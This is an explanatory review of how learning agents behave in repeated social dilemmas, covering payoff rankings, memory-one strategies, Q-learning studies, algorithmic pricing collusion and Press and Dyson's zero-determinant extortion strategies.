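# Learning agents in social dilemmas: cooperation, exploitation and the influence of one fairness-minded learner

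## Social dilemmas, repeated games and learning agents

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent has a reason to act selfishly, although all would do better if all cooperated. A game is any situation in which a participant's payoff depends on the choices of others as well as its own. The participants, called agents or players, may be people, animals, firms or computer programs. In overfishing, a standard example, each boat gains by catching more, but the stock collapses if every boat does so. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, give deforestation, Internet congestion and the pricing algorithms of competing sellers as other examples.

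Classical game theory studies what fully rational players would do in social dilemmas. Much later work studies agents that start out knowing little and learn by trial and error while the agents around them do the same. When every learner pursues only its own payoff, they often reach an outcome that none of them wants. Biologists, economists and AI researchers have all studied whether a single learner with a different aim can lead both players to a better outcome while its partner still pursues only its own payoff. Understanding their work requires some game theory and a little reinforcement learning.

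### Four payoffs, several games

The simplest dilemmas have two players, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector gets T, the temptation. The ranking of these four numbers determines what kind of conflict the players face. The sample payoffs below come from *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), in which McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues simulated pairs of learners in each game.

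| Game | Ranking | Sample R, S, T, P | Stable outcome of a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 1, −1, 2, 0 | Both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 5, 1, 4, 2 | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Snowdrift (Chicken) | T > R > S > P | 3, 0, 4, −1 | One cooperates, the other defects |
| Hero | S > T > R ≥ P | 1, 3, 2, 0 | One cooperates, the other defects |

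*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) labels the two motives for defecting greed and fear. Greed is present when T > R, so exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with one. Fear is present when P > S, so defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with one. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, Snowdrift has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

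On the usual definitions, the hero game is not a social dilemma. If both players cooperate, either can play the hero by switching to D, which raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 and its partner's from 1 to 3. The players disagree only about who should take which role. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) rescales every game so that R = 1 and P = 0 and then sorts games by the signs of S and T − R, which puts the hero game among the snowdrift games. A game's classification therefore depends partly on the scheme used. The meaning of "social dilemma" has also changed. Fatima and colleagues recount that Dawes's definition from the 1970s included only games in which defecting is best whatever the other player does. Most authors now follow Liebrand's broader 1983 definition, which includes snowdrift and the stag hunt.

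From here on, the running example is the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma with two parameters. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b. With b = 2 and c = 1, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gains 2. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating.

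### Best replies and many equilibria

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible given what the other player does. When each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the donation game, defecting is the best reply to either move, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

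Repeating the game can make cooperation an equilibrium. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability λ. One of them uses tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the co-player's last move. A partner that always cooperates earns 1 per round. A partner that always defects earns 2 in the first round and nothing afterwards, which averages 2(1 − λ) per round when each round is weighted by its probability of being played. A partner that alternates, starting with defection, averages (2 − λ)/(1 + λ). Both averages fall below 1 when λ exceeds 1/2, which is c/b. Tit-for-tat is then a best reply to itself, so two tit-for-tat players form an equilibrium with full cooperation. Always defecting is also a best reply to itself, whatever the value of λ, so permanent defection remains an equilibrium too.

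These are only two of many equilibria. Folk theorems, which *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) credits to Friedman (1971) and to Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. In the donation game, that means more than 0. Players keep to the pattern because whoever leaves it faces defection from then on. Among memory-one strategies, which the next part defines, McAvoy and colleagues list four types of symmetric equilibrium in the repeated donation game. The players both cooperate, both defect, take turns, or use "equalizers", strategies that fix the co-player's payoff whatever it does.

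Equilibrium analysis shows which outcomes could last, but not which will occur. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give this as the reason to study learning. The learning rule can determine which equilibrium players reach. In Wang and Wu's (2026) model, from *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, players test their beliefs about one another and explore new ones more often when their payoffs are low. The player with the lowest payoff is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, and over time play settles near equilibria that maximize the lowest payoff. When the players are firms choosing how much to produce, and they have enough patience, memory and accurate monitoring, the same process ends in collusion, which can benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

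### Long-run payoffs from a four-state chain

A strategy may depend on the whole history of play, so the number of possible strategies is enormous. Much of the research therefore considers only memory-one strategies, which depend on just the last round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, (p<sub>CC</sub>, p<sub>CD</sub>, p<sub>DC</sub>, p<sub>DD</sub>), plus one for the opening move. The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's. Always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0) and tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Another well-known strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, is (1, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round.

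Two memory-one players generate a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The states are the four possible outcomes of a round: CC, CD, DC and DD. Because the players choose independently, the probability of each transition is the product of the probabilities that each player makes the required move. Following the chain forward gives the share of rounds the pair spends in each state, and a player's long-run payoff is the average of R, S, T and P weighted by those shares.

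Take tit-for-tat (player X) against always-defect (player Y), and let each make the opposite of its intended move 10% of the time. X's strategy becomes (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and Y's becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Since X reacts only to Y's last move and Y reacts to nothing, the chain has just two distinct rows:

| Last round (X's move, Y's move) | Next: CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC or DC | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
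| CD or DD | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Y cooperates in 10% of rounds, always by accident. X cooperates in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of them. The shares of rounds settle at 0.018 for mutual cooperation, 0.162 for X cooperating alone, 0.082 for Y cooperating alone and 0.738 for mutual defection. X's payoff per round is then 0.018 × 1 + 0.162 × (−1) + 0.082 × 2 = 0.02, and Y's is 0.018 × 1 + 0.162 × 2 + 0.082 × (−1) = 0.26. Both are far below the payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation.

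The model includes slips because long-run payoffs can otherwise depend on the opening moves, as *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (2026) points out. Without slips, two tit-for-tat players who both open with C cooperate forever, but if one of them opens with D, they take turns defecting forever. With slips, the long-run share of rounds spent in each state is unique and doesn't depend on the opening moves. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) uses this to compute the shares. With slips of any size, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their rounds in each state and earn only 0.5 each. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections, does better against itself.

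How much forgiveness a player can afford follows from a short calculation by Wolfe and Plotkin. They study reactive strategies, which cooperate with probability p after the co-player cooperates and q after it defects. The difference r = p − q is the player's degree of reciprocity. If X cooperates in a share x of rounds, Y cooperates in a share q + rx, using Y's own q and r. X's payoff is therefore

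bq + (br − c)x.

Each extra unit of cooperation lowers X's payoff by c and raises it by br through Y's response. X therefore gains from cooperating exactly when Y's reciprocity, r, exceeds c/b, which is 1/2 in the running example. Tit-for-tat with 10% slips has r = 0.8, well above this threshold. Always-defect and always-cooperate both have r = 0, so even an unconditional cooperator gives a self-interested partner no reason to cooperate. Generous tit-for-tat with p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 is exactly at the threshold, and two such players cooperate in 80% of rounds and earn 0.8 each. One player's reciprocity thus controls whether the other gains from cooperating. Extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains, depends on this control.

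### Learning by trial and error

A player can learn its strategy through reinforcement learning. The learner isn't told which action is right. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and comes to favour those that have brought higher rewards. Fatima and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", according to which animals tend to repeat responses that bring rewards and avoid those that bring punishment. In a repeated game, the reward is the round's payoff. The learner tries to increase its return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. In one interpretation, given in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so γ is equivalent to λ in the repeated game. At γ = 0.95, the agent expects about 20 more steps. At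 γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, gives the probability that a learner takes each available action in each situation. A memory-one strategy is a policy for a learner that can distinguish only the opening round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

The value of a situation is the return a learner can expect from it under a given policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in situation s and then following the policy. Against error-free tit-for-tat with γ = 0.9, always cooperating has a value of 10 from the first round, and always defecting has a value of 2. A learner given these values would cooperate, but it has to estimate them from experience.

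Q-learning is one way to do so. The learner keeps an estimate for every pair of situation and action. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, it updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. With every estimate at 0 and α = 0.1, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 and raises the estimate for defection to 0.2, whereas cooperating earns 1 and raises the estimate for cooperation to 0.1. The loss from retaliation comes a round later and affects the estimate for defection only through the value of the next situation. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks a random one to keep exploring. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network computes the estimates, and the method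 is called a deep Q-network.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly. The learner computes which small change to them would raise its return fastest, then makes that change. For reactive strategies, Wolfe and Plotkin derive the direction of this change exactly, and both of its components contain the factor br − c, where r is the co-player's reciprocity. A self-interested gradient learner therefore raises both of its cooperation probabilities when the co-player's reciprocity exceeds c/b and lowers both when it is below c/b. McAvoy and colleagues use a cruder version of this idea, in which a learner draws a random strategy close to its current one and keeps it if it scores better on the learner's objective.

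All these methods were designed for a single learner in a stable environment. In independent learning, each agent runs its own algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. That environment changes as the others learn, so Q-learning loses its single-learner guarantee of finding the best policy.

### From single moves to whole policies

Markov games model situations where cooperation takes a series of decisions, such as limiting catches throughout a fishing season, rather than one move as in the donation game. At each step, every agent observes all or part of the environment's state and chooses an action. The agents' joint action determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A repeated matrix game is a Markov game with a single state.

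Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to extend the payoff rankings of matrix games to Markov games. Their definition uses two separate sets of policies, one classed as cooperating and the other as defecting. R is the long-run payoff to each policy when two cooperative policies play each other from a given starting state, and the other pairings give S, T and P. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and either greed or fear is present.

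In their Gathering game, two players collect apples, worth 1 each, on a grid. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no reward, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. The researchers used policies learned with plentiful apples and short removals, which seldom fired, as the cooperative set. The defecting set consisted of aggressive policies learned when apples were scarce and removals long. When the researchers matched the two kinds against each other, the payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

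Sorting policies this way is somewhat arbitrary, because cooperativeness comes in degrees, someone has to choose where each set begins, and some policies belong to neither. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a different definition of a social dilemma, which covers any number of players and requires that an agent's cooperation raise the group's total reward whatever the others do. A stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2 meets the definition of Leibo and colleagues but not this one, because a lone cooperator cuts the pair's total from 4 to 3. In such a game, an agent that tries to improve the outcome by cooperating first makes the pair worse off until its partner cooperates too.

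### Acts, strategies, objectives and outcomes

The word "cooperation" can describe an act or a strategy, and the two need not go together. A cooperative act is a single choice of C, or in Gathering a stretch of play without the beam. A cooperative strategy is a rule that tends to sustain mutual cooperation, though it may defect often. Tit-for-tat, for example, can make cooperation worthwhile for a partner because it answers every defection with one of its own. Always-cooperate never punishes defection, so a partner can exploit it.

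An other-regarding objective is different again, since it concerns what a learner is trying to increase. A self-interested learner that faces tit-for-tat may end up cooperating in every round because doing so raises its own payoff. Conversely, an other-regarding objective does not guarantee mutual cooperation or high payoffs. McAvoy and colleagues paired a self-interested learner with one that tried only to increase the two players' total payoff. The second learner tended to cooperate unconditionally while its partner defected. When they replaced it with a learner that tried only to make payoffs equal, the payoffs were equal but low.

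Efficiency is a property of outcomes, measured by the players' total payoff. Nowak scores it on a scale from the lowest average payoff that a repeated game allows to the highest. In the donation game, this score equals the rate of cooperation. The slip-prone pair above earns a total of 0.28 out of a possible 2, or 14%, which is the average of their cooperation rates of 18% and 10%. In other games, efficiency and the rate of cooperation can differ. In a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = −1, T = 9 and P = 0, players who always cooperate earn 3 each, while players who take turns exploiting each other average 4. Taking turns earns more than constant cooperation whenever S + T exceeds 2R. Leibo and colleagues exclude such games by definition, whereas McAvoy and Nowak include them, partly because learning to take turns is a harder test than learning to cooperate every time.

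Efficiency and fairness do not always go together. Two players who always defect in the donation game earn 0 each, which is equal but inefficient. In McAvoy and colleagues' simulations of the hero game, pairs of self-interested learners reached an approximately efficient outcome over 99% of the time but an approximately fair one only 32% of the time, because one player often kept the better role permanently.

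Comparing how close players' payoffs are is a sensible way to measure fairness when their positions are interchangeable. Suppose instead that one player's help is worth 5 to the other, who can only give help worth 2 in return, and that helping costs either player 1. Mutual cooperation then gives one player 4 and the other 1. The worse-off player could equalise the payoffs by cooperating half the time, but each would then get 1.5, and the total would fall from 5 to 3. For games of this kind, McAvoy and colleagues compare the players' payoffs with those they would get if they swapped strategies. By that test, mutual cooperation is fair even though one player gets four times as much as the other.

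## Why self-interested learners often end in mutual defection

Cooperation pays a self-interested learner only when the co-player reciprocates strongly enough, which in the donation game means

b(p − q) > c.

Here p and q are the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after the learner cooperates and after it defects. With b = 2 and c = 1, p − q must exceed 1/2 for the learner to gain by cooperating. Most strategies don't react that strongly to the learner's choice, which is the main reason self-interested learners drift towards defection.

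### Few partners make cooperation pay

Suppose a strategy cooperates with probability p after the other player cooperates and with probability q after the other player defects, and both are chosen at random between 0 and 1. The possible pairs fill a square with sides of length 1. If the benefit of cooperation, b, is twice its cost, c, the pairs with p − q > c/b form a triangle in the corner around tit-for-tat (p = 1, q = 0). Its two short sides are each 1/2 long, so it covers one-eighth of the square. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) gives the general formula for this area as (1 − c/b)²/2. If the benefit is five times the cost, the share rises to 32%. It never reaches half, however large the benefit, because half of all strategies cooperate more often after defection than after cooperation.

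If two learners both start with random strategies, then in 49 cases out of 64 neither reacts strongly enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other. Both do in only one case. In the remaining 14, only one learner does, and that learner gains by defecting more because the other doesn't reward its cooperation.

In a pair with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, each player cooperates half the time and earns 0.5 per round. A player gives up 1 by cooperating and, because the gap between p and q is only 0.2, gets back 0.4. If player X learns to defect in every round, Y still cooperates 40% of the time, so X's payoff rises to 0.8 and Y's falls to −0.4. Y then learns to defect too, which raises its own payoff to 0 and lowers X's to 0. Each player improved its own payoff when it changed strategy, but the pair's total fell from 1 to 0.

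LaPorte and Nowak describe the same drift in a population where everyone uses one strategy and small changes in strategy spread if they increase the payoff. Two gradient learners that start with identical strategies follow the same path as this population. They end at a generous form of tit-for-tat if p − q starts above c/b, and with no cooperation if it starts below. Small steps never move the players across this threshold.

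Once both players always defect, p and q are both 0, so neither player reciprocates cooperation. A learner that starts cooperating in a small share x of rounds earns −cx instead of 0, so it returns to defecting. If it instead changes only its response to cooperation, it gives its partner a reason to cooperate, but its own payoff stays at 0 because the partner never cooperates. A learner that accepts only improvements will reject this change. To escape mutual defection, one player must become willing to reciprocate and the other must try cooperating, and neither gains from its own change unless the other also changes.

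McAvoy and colleagues simulated this situation with memory-one strategies, which have more parameters than p and q but also lead to mutual defection. Pairs of self-interested learners that both started by always defecting never moved away from mutual defection, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. When pairs started with random strategies, only about 6% ended in mutual cooperation at b = 2 and c = 1, though a higher ratio helped.

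### When the partner is learning too

Each learner's environment also changes as the other learns, a problem called non-stationarity. If a Q-learner's partner used to play tit-for-tat but now always defects, the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating stays too high until new losses lower it.

Self-interested learners can end in mutual defection even without such errors. In McAvoy and colleagues' study, learners compared exact payoffs against the partner's current strategy, and most pairs still ended in defection. Once both players always defect, each faces a partner whose strategy stays the same, and neither has any reason to change.

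Non-stationarity can also occur without a dilemma. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996) reports on four elevator cars in a simulated ten-storey building. In one version, each car had its own Q-learning network, so its environment changed as the other three learned. All four received the same reward, based on how long passengers waited, so no car could gain at another's expense. The average wait fell to 14.9 seconds, slightly below the 15.1 seconds achieved by the best of eight conventional controllers. Independent learners can therefore coordinate well when their interests coincide. Fatima and colleagues say in their survey that non-stationarity is a problem throughout multi-agent learning and that a social dilemma compounds it.

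### Q-learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In an early study, *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) had Q-learners play either the fixed strategy tit-for-tat or each other. The payoffs were R = 0.3, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 0.1. Some learners kept their estimates in a table indexed by recent moves. Others used a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

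With these payoffs, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate if the discount factor γ is above 2/3, alternate between defecting and cooperating if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, and always defect if γ is below 1/4. According to Barto, whose project included the study, a table learner found the best reply in all 100 games at every value of γ the researchers tried.

Learners did much worse when paired with each other. The researchers set γ to 0.95 to encourage cooperation and ran 100 games of 300,000 rounds for each pairing. They examined the last 100 rounds of each game and seldom found clear cooperation. Pairs of table learners came closest to cooperating, but some settled into lopsided cycles in which one player always cooperated and the other defected every other round. If either player used a recurrent network, the pair cooperated much less. The researchers suggested that the networks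 needed more training examples and therefore a longer period of exploration.

Some of the defection in the study may reflect how soon the learners stopped exploring. They chose almost at random at first, then less so as a "temperature" setting fell by 0.1% per round, and they stopped exploring after about 6,200 of the 300,000 rounds. When the temperature fell ten times more slowly, learners with memories of one to three rounds cooperated significantly more in games with each other.

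Pairs cooperated most when both learners remembered only one round, but a learner that remembered more rounds than its partner earned slightly more on average.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Two decades later, Leibo and colleagues studied independent learners in games where cooperation takes a series of actions. Each agent trained its own deep Q-network.

In Gathering, where players collect apples and can remove each other with a beam, the researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removal lasted. They trained the agents for 40 million steps and measured how often players fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. When firing rates changed during training, they almost always rose.

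In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set capture distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The researchers treated hunting alone as defection and measured the average number of wolves present at a capture. Joint captures became more common as the group reward and the capture distance increased. Some wolves learned to meet first and hunt together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

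Gathering and Wolfpack both often had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the skills involved. Defecting in Gathering requires hitting a moving rival, which is harder than collecting apples, while cooperating in Wolfpack requires hunting together, which is harder than hunting alone. A payoff table omits this difference in difficulty, so it can't be used to predict which behaviour a learner will find first.

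Gathering is a limited test of whether learners can overcome a dilemma. When apples grow back faster than one player can collect them, removing the rival brings no gain, so agents that leave each other alone have not resisted any temptation to attack. The networks also received only the current view of the grid, so an agent had little means of punishing a partner for an attack that was no longer visible.

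### When independent learners cooperate

Fatima and colleagues note that studies of learning in social dilemmas have often seemed to contradict each other because each examined only a few parameters. Several papers from 2026 explain some of these differences by working out when cooperation is stable for Q-learners.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed independent Q-learners that remember one round of the donation game. The researchers found two cooperative strategies that can be stable when both learners use them. Grim trigger cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ends cooperation for good. Win-stay, lose-shift also cooperates after mutual defection, so both learners return to cooperation after a defection.

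Two rounds of play determine whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable. If both players cooperate, each earns b − c per round. A player that defects in the first round earns b, but both players then defect and earn 0 in the second round before cooperation resumes. Defecting therefore gains c now and loses b − c one round later, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable when γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c/(b − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, γ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Grim trigger requires only γ > c/b, but one exploratory defection can end cooperation.

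Tit-for-tat isn't stable for these learners, although it is a best reply to itself in the ordinary repeated game. A Q-learner estimates the value of each action after every outcome, including outcomes that arise only through exploration. If its partner plays tit-for-tat and has just defected by accident, a patient learner does better by cooperating than by retaliating, so it moves gradually from tit-for-tat towards always cooperating.

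Even when a cooperative strategy is stable, learners may not spend much time near it. In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) studied how often learners cooperate if they never stop exploring and so keep moving between strategies. They compared how much payoff a learner loses by making a mistake under each strategy. The larger the loss from a wrong action, the less likely random fluctuations are to make that action look better.

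In the donation game with rare exploration, if two players always defect, one who cooperates by mistake loses c, the cost of cooperating. If both play win-stay, lose-shift, one who defects by mistake loses γ(b − c) − c, where b is the benefit of receiving cooperation and γ is the discount factor. The second loss is larger only when γ > 2c/(b − c), so the benefit must be more than three times the cost even for very patient learners.

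| Condition for cooperation | Requirement | b = 2, c = 1 | b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger is stable, though fragile | γ > c/b | γ > 0.5 | γ > 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is stable | γ > c/(b − c) | Impossible | γ > 0.25 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift is more robust than always-defect | γ > 2c/(b − c) | Impossible | γ > 0.5 |

More exploration raises the last threshold. If learners choose at random in 10% of rounds, the threshold at b = 5 and c = 1 rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

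Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million rounds. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 at predicting whether cooperation or defection would dominate, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. It is still a rule of thumb, and the main tests covered only learning and exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.2. With slower learning or rarer exploration, the starting point could still influence behaviour after 200 million rounds.

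Simulations with higher benefits confirm that independent learners can learn to cooperate. Geng and colleagues set b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999 and gave the learners initial estimates that favoured defection. The learners moved from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift. However, their exploration rate started at 100% and fell gradually to 1%, so they encountered plenty of cooperation early on, unlike McAvoy and colleagues' learners, which started from strict mutual defection.

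Random variation in experience can also help learners leave defection. Geng and colleagues showed this in a stag hunt, with a Q-learner that played against itself and updated its estimates after each batch of rounds. With smaller batches, the estimates were noisier and the learner switched from defection to cooperation sooner. Every small step away from mutual defection lowers the learner's payoff or leaves it unchanged. Exact payoffs reveal this, but noisy estimates can hide it long enough for cooperation to start.

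The effect of the learning rate varies more. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation was highest when learners changed their estimates slowly and valued the future. The payoffs match a donation game in which the benefit is six times the cost. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) reports the same pattern for learners that also receive feedback through reputation. Fast learning overwrites past experience and favours short-term gains.

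In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), by contrast, faster learning reduced cooperation when players on a grid had few neighbours and increased it when they had many. Players with many neighbours meet many different situations but see each one rarely, so they benefit from learning more from each experience. Patience mattered more than the learning rate, and cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size when the discount factor γ was 0.7 or less.

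Patience can also increase defection. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with higher discount factors defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack. They suggest that this happens in Gathering because an agent that fires benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself. Patience supports cooperation when retaliation comes later than the gain from defecting, but a delayed gain gives patient agents more reason to defect.

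Changes in the environment can also link a learner's current action to its later payoff, even without memory of a partner's last move. In one of Geng and colleagues' games, any defection moves the players to a poorer environment, and mutual cooperation restores the richer one. Learners there can sustain unconditional cooperation without observing each other's past moves. Reputation can also provide this link. In *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) simulated 50 independent Q-learners with b = 10 and c = 1. Cooperation was high under a rule that gave agents good reputations for helping good agents and refusing to help bad ones. The design helped the learners somewhat, since each one credited any help it received to its own last action and so didn't have to discover that link itself.

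Even when agents can learn to cooperate, doing so can take a very long time. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes two learners that came to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma at γ = 0.95. The result depended largely on how quickly exploration declined. After a million rounds, agents whose exploration declined faster had earned about 17% more than agents that reached the best outcome more slowly, although the faster ones hadn't settled on a single equilibrium. A method that eventually finds cooperation can therefore lose more reward while learning than it gains by cooperating.

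### Do pricing algorithms reciprocate?

Competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each can gain by undercutting its rivals, but all earn less if all do so. Keeping prices high is the cooperative choice for the sellers, although their customers pay more as a result.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that used Q-learning to set prices in repeated competition. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished deviations for a limited period, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when the researchers varied the number of firms, made their costs or demand unequal, or introduced uncertainty.

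If these strategies are truly reciprocal, each firm keeps its price high because a cut would provoke retaliation and lose money. According to Meylahn and Schäfer, critics (Abada and Lambin in 2023, and Lambin in 2024) instead identified the gradual end of exploration as a key cause of cooperative pricing. On this view, the apparent punishments may be by-products of the learning process.

A simpler case from Geng and colleagues shows how too little exploration can produce cooperation without reciprocity. They analysed two identical Q-learners in a one-shot donation game, where neither could respond to the other's past moves. While both cooperate, each rarely tries defection, so its estimate for defection rises slowly. Once that estimate overtakes the one for cooperation, both learners start defecting. They then earn nothing, so the estimate for defection drops quickly and both return to cooperating.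 With b = 2 and c = 1, learners with optimistic initial estimates can stay in this cycle if they explore in less than about 29% of rounds. They cooperate most of the time, although defecting would always give a higher payoff.

Calvano and colleagues observed firms punishing price cuts, which is evidence against such a simple explanation for pricing, since the one-shot learners had no way to punish. But firms that punish price cuts may still have missed a profitable way to undercut their rivals. The dispute is about whether a price cut would lose money once rivals respond.

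Meylahn and Schäfer's results show that cooperation doesn't require exploration to end. Their learners explored throughout, and win-stay, lose-shift could still dominate when the payoffs and the learners' patience were favourable. This answers part of the criticism for a prisoner's dilemma with two actions, but it doesn't establish why algorithms reach high prices in a market with many possible prices.

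Independent, self-interested learners tend to end in mutual defection when cooperation brings only a modest benefit, when they give little weight to the future, or when their present actions don't affect how others will treat them. With large benefits, enough weight on the future and suitable exploration, they can learn to cooperate and keep doing so for long periods. Even then, always defecting usually remains an equilibrium, and a pair that reaches it may take a very long time to leave.

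## Fixed strategies that steer a self-interested learner

Two self-interested learners can stay in mutual defection because neither gives the other a reason to cooperate. A player with a fixed strategy can give a learner that reason by rewarding cooperation strongly enough. The fixed strategy also determines how the two players share the gains, and it can leave most of them to the player using it.

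### How one player ties the payoffs together

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the two long-run payoffs to satisfy a linear equation, whatever the other player does. They called the strategies that do this zero-determinant (ZD) because, in their proof, they wrote the payoffs as determinants and chose a strategy that makes one determinant zero, though a shorter argument gives the same equation.

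Let v<sub>CC</sub>, v<sub>CD</sub>, v<sub>DC</sub> and v<sub>DD</sub> be the long-run shares of rounds with each outcome, with player X's move written first. X cooperates in a share v<sub>CC</sub> + v<sub>CD</sub> of rounds. In the long run this share is the same from one round to the next, so it must equal the share that X's strategy produces when applied to the four outcomes. Subtracting one from the other gives

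v<sub>CC</sub>(p<sub>CC</sub> − 1) + v<sub>CD</sub>(p<sub>CD</sub> − 1) + v<sub>DC</sub> p<sub>DC</sub> + v<sub>DD</sub> p<sub>DD</sub> = 0.

The co-player, Y, influences the shares, but the equation holds whatever Y does. X alone controls the four multipliers. Suppose X sets the multiplier for each outcome equal to

φ[(X's payoff − P) − χ(Y's payoff − P)],

using the payoffs from that outcome. The sum then turns into an equation between the average payoffs s<sub>X</sub> and s<sub>Y</sub>:

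s<sub>X</sub> − P = χ(s<sub>Y</sub> − P).

Each side measures how much a player gains compared with mutual defection. The number χ is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, X gains three times as much as Y. The positive number φ scales X's reactions. It drops out of the equation, but it must be small enough to keep all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The equation still holds if Y remembers more than one round. Press and Dyson proved that if X looks back only one round, any longer-memory strategy Y uses gives the same average payoffs as some memory-one strategy. The equation also holds if Y changes strategy quickly.

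With other multipliers, X can hold Y's payoff at any level between P and R, as the equalizers mentioned earlier do. But X can't fix its own payoff this way in the prisoner's dilemma.

### An extortioner at work

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, programmed a computer player with the strategy (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0). The payoffs, in euros, were R = 0.30, S = 0, T = 0.50 and P = 0.10. The strategy follows from the formula with χ = 3 and φ = 10/13:

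| Last round (X, Y) | X's gain over P | Y's gain over P | X's gain − 3 × Y's gain | Multiplier | X cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.308 | 0.692 |
| CD | −0.10 | 0.40 | −1.30 | −1 | 0 |
| DC | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Y cooperates in every round, X cooperates with probability 0.692 after cooperating and 0.538 after defecting. The share of rounds in which X cooperates, x, therefore satisfies x = 0.692x + 0.538(1 − x), so x is about 64%. Y earns 0.30 when X cooperates and nothing when X defects, for an average of 0.19. X earns 0.30 when it cooperates and 0.50 when it defects, for an average of 0.37. Compared with mutual defection, X gains 0.27 and Y gains 0.09.

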